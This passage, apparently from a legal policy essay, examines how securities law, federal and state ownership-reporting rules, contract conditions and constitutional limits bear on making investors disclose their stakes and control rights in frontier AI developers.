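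Extending Schedule 13D to these stakes would be harder. The SEC could amend its rule excluding non-voting shares, but Congress limited section 13(d) to registered classes of shares, and Anthropic has not registered its Class N shares. The SEC also has little power over companies that have not sold shares to the public and do not have enough shareholders to be required to register. For any company, it would have to show that a new reporting duty served investors, which is difficult if the real purpose is AI safety.

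Congress has none of these limits. Its Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many private companies to tell the Treasury, in confidence, which people owned at least 25% of them or had "substantial control". A federal appeals court upheld the law in December 2025. But the Act exempted companies with more than 20 full-time US employees and $5 million in sales, so it would not have covered a frontier developer. In March 2025, the Treasury also exempted all companies formed in the United States. A law for AI developers could survive in court but still achieve little if it let the agency in charge write exemptions this broad.

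A state can act sooner. From January 1, 2027, New York will collect the names of private developers' large owners under section 1428, and it can require other information on the form. It has less power over investors outside the state, so it would probably have to put the whole reporting duty on the developer. Congress could also override the state's requirement.

The federal government could instead make reporting a condition of its contracts. It could adapt the form defense contractors use to report foreign ties so that it asks the same questions about cloud companies. This would need no new agency, but it would cover only developers that wanted government business, and a later administration could drop it. Courts also expect such conditions to relate to purchasing. In 2022 and 2023, several appeals courts ruled against President Biden's vaccine requirement for contractors, partly because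 they thought it went beyond his purchasing powers. Asking who could influence or cut off a supplier is much closer to ordinary purchasing.

### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel companies to speak, as well as its power to silence them. The Supreme Court has been most lenient toward requirements to disclose plain facts. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), it let Ohio require lawyers to state in their advertisements that clients might owe costs if they lost, which the Court described as "purely factual and uncontroversial information". Judges disagree about how far that leniency extends beyond advertising, but the size of a stake or the length of a contract is about as factual as a disclosure can be.

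Disclosure rules are more vulnerable in court when they make companies describe themselves in the government's terms. In 2015 an appeals court confirmed that the SEC could not force manufacturers to say that their products had not been found free of minerals that finance war in central Africa, but it left most of the reporting rule in place. In 2024 another appeals court sided with the social media company X against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

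A reporting form for AI stakes would therefore be legally safer if it required investors to disclose the text of any veto rights, rather than say whether they "control" a developer or make it less safe. Questions about an investor's plans carry more legal risk than questions about its contracts. A federal court upheld Schedule 13D, which asks about plans, in the case against Elon Musk, but the court relied on the law's role in protecting investors.

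Keeping the reports confidential would not remove the constitutional problem. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities give the state their major donors' names, even though the state was supposed to keep the names private. One reason was that investigators had hardly used the lists. Donors have a stronger claim to privacy than cloud companies do, because the donors' claim rested on the freedom to join and support causes.

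The ruling still gives lawmakers a legal reason to take the objection that nobody would act on the reports seriously. They could require the regulator to compare each report with the developer's safety plan and publish a yearly summary. They could also let the reporting duty expire after five years unless the regulator showed how it had used the information.

Trade secrets are also protected as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation if it promises to keep data secret and then discloses it. In 2002 an appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that could have made cigarette companies' ingredient lists public. A legislature that wanted to make some compute terms public would therefore have to say which ones before developers handed them over. It would face less legal risk if it left out prices.
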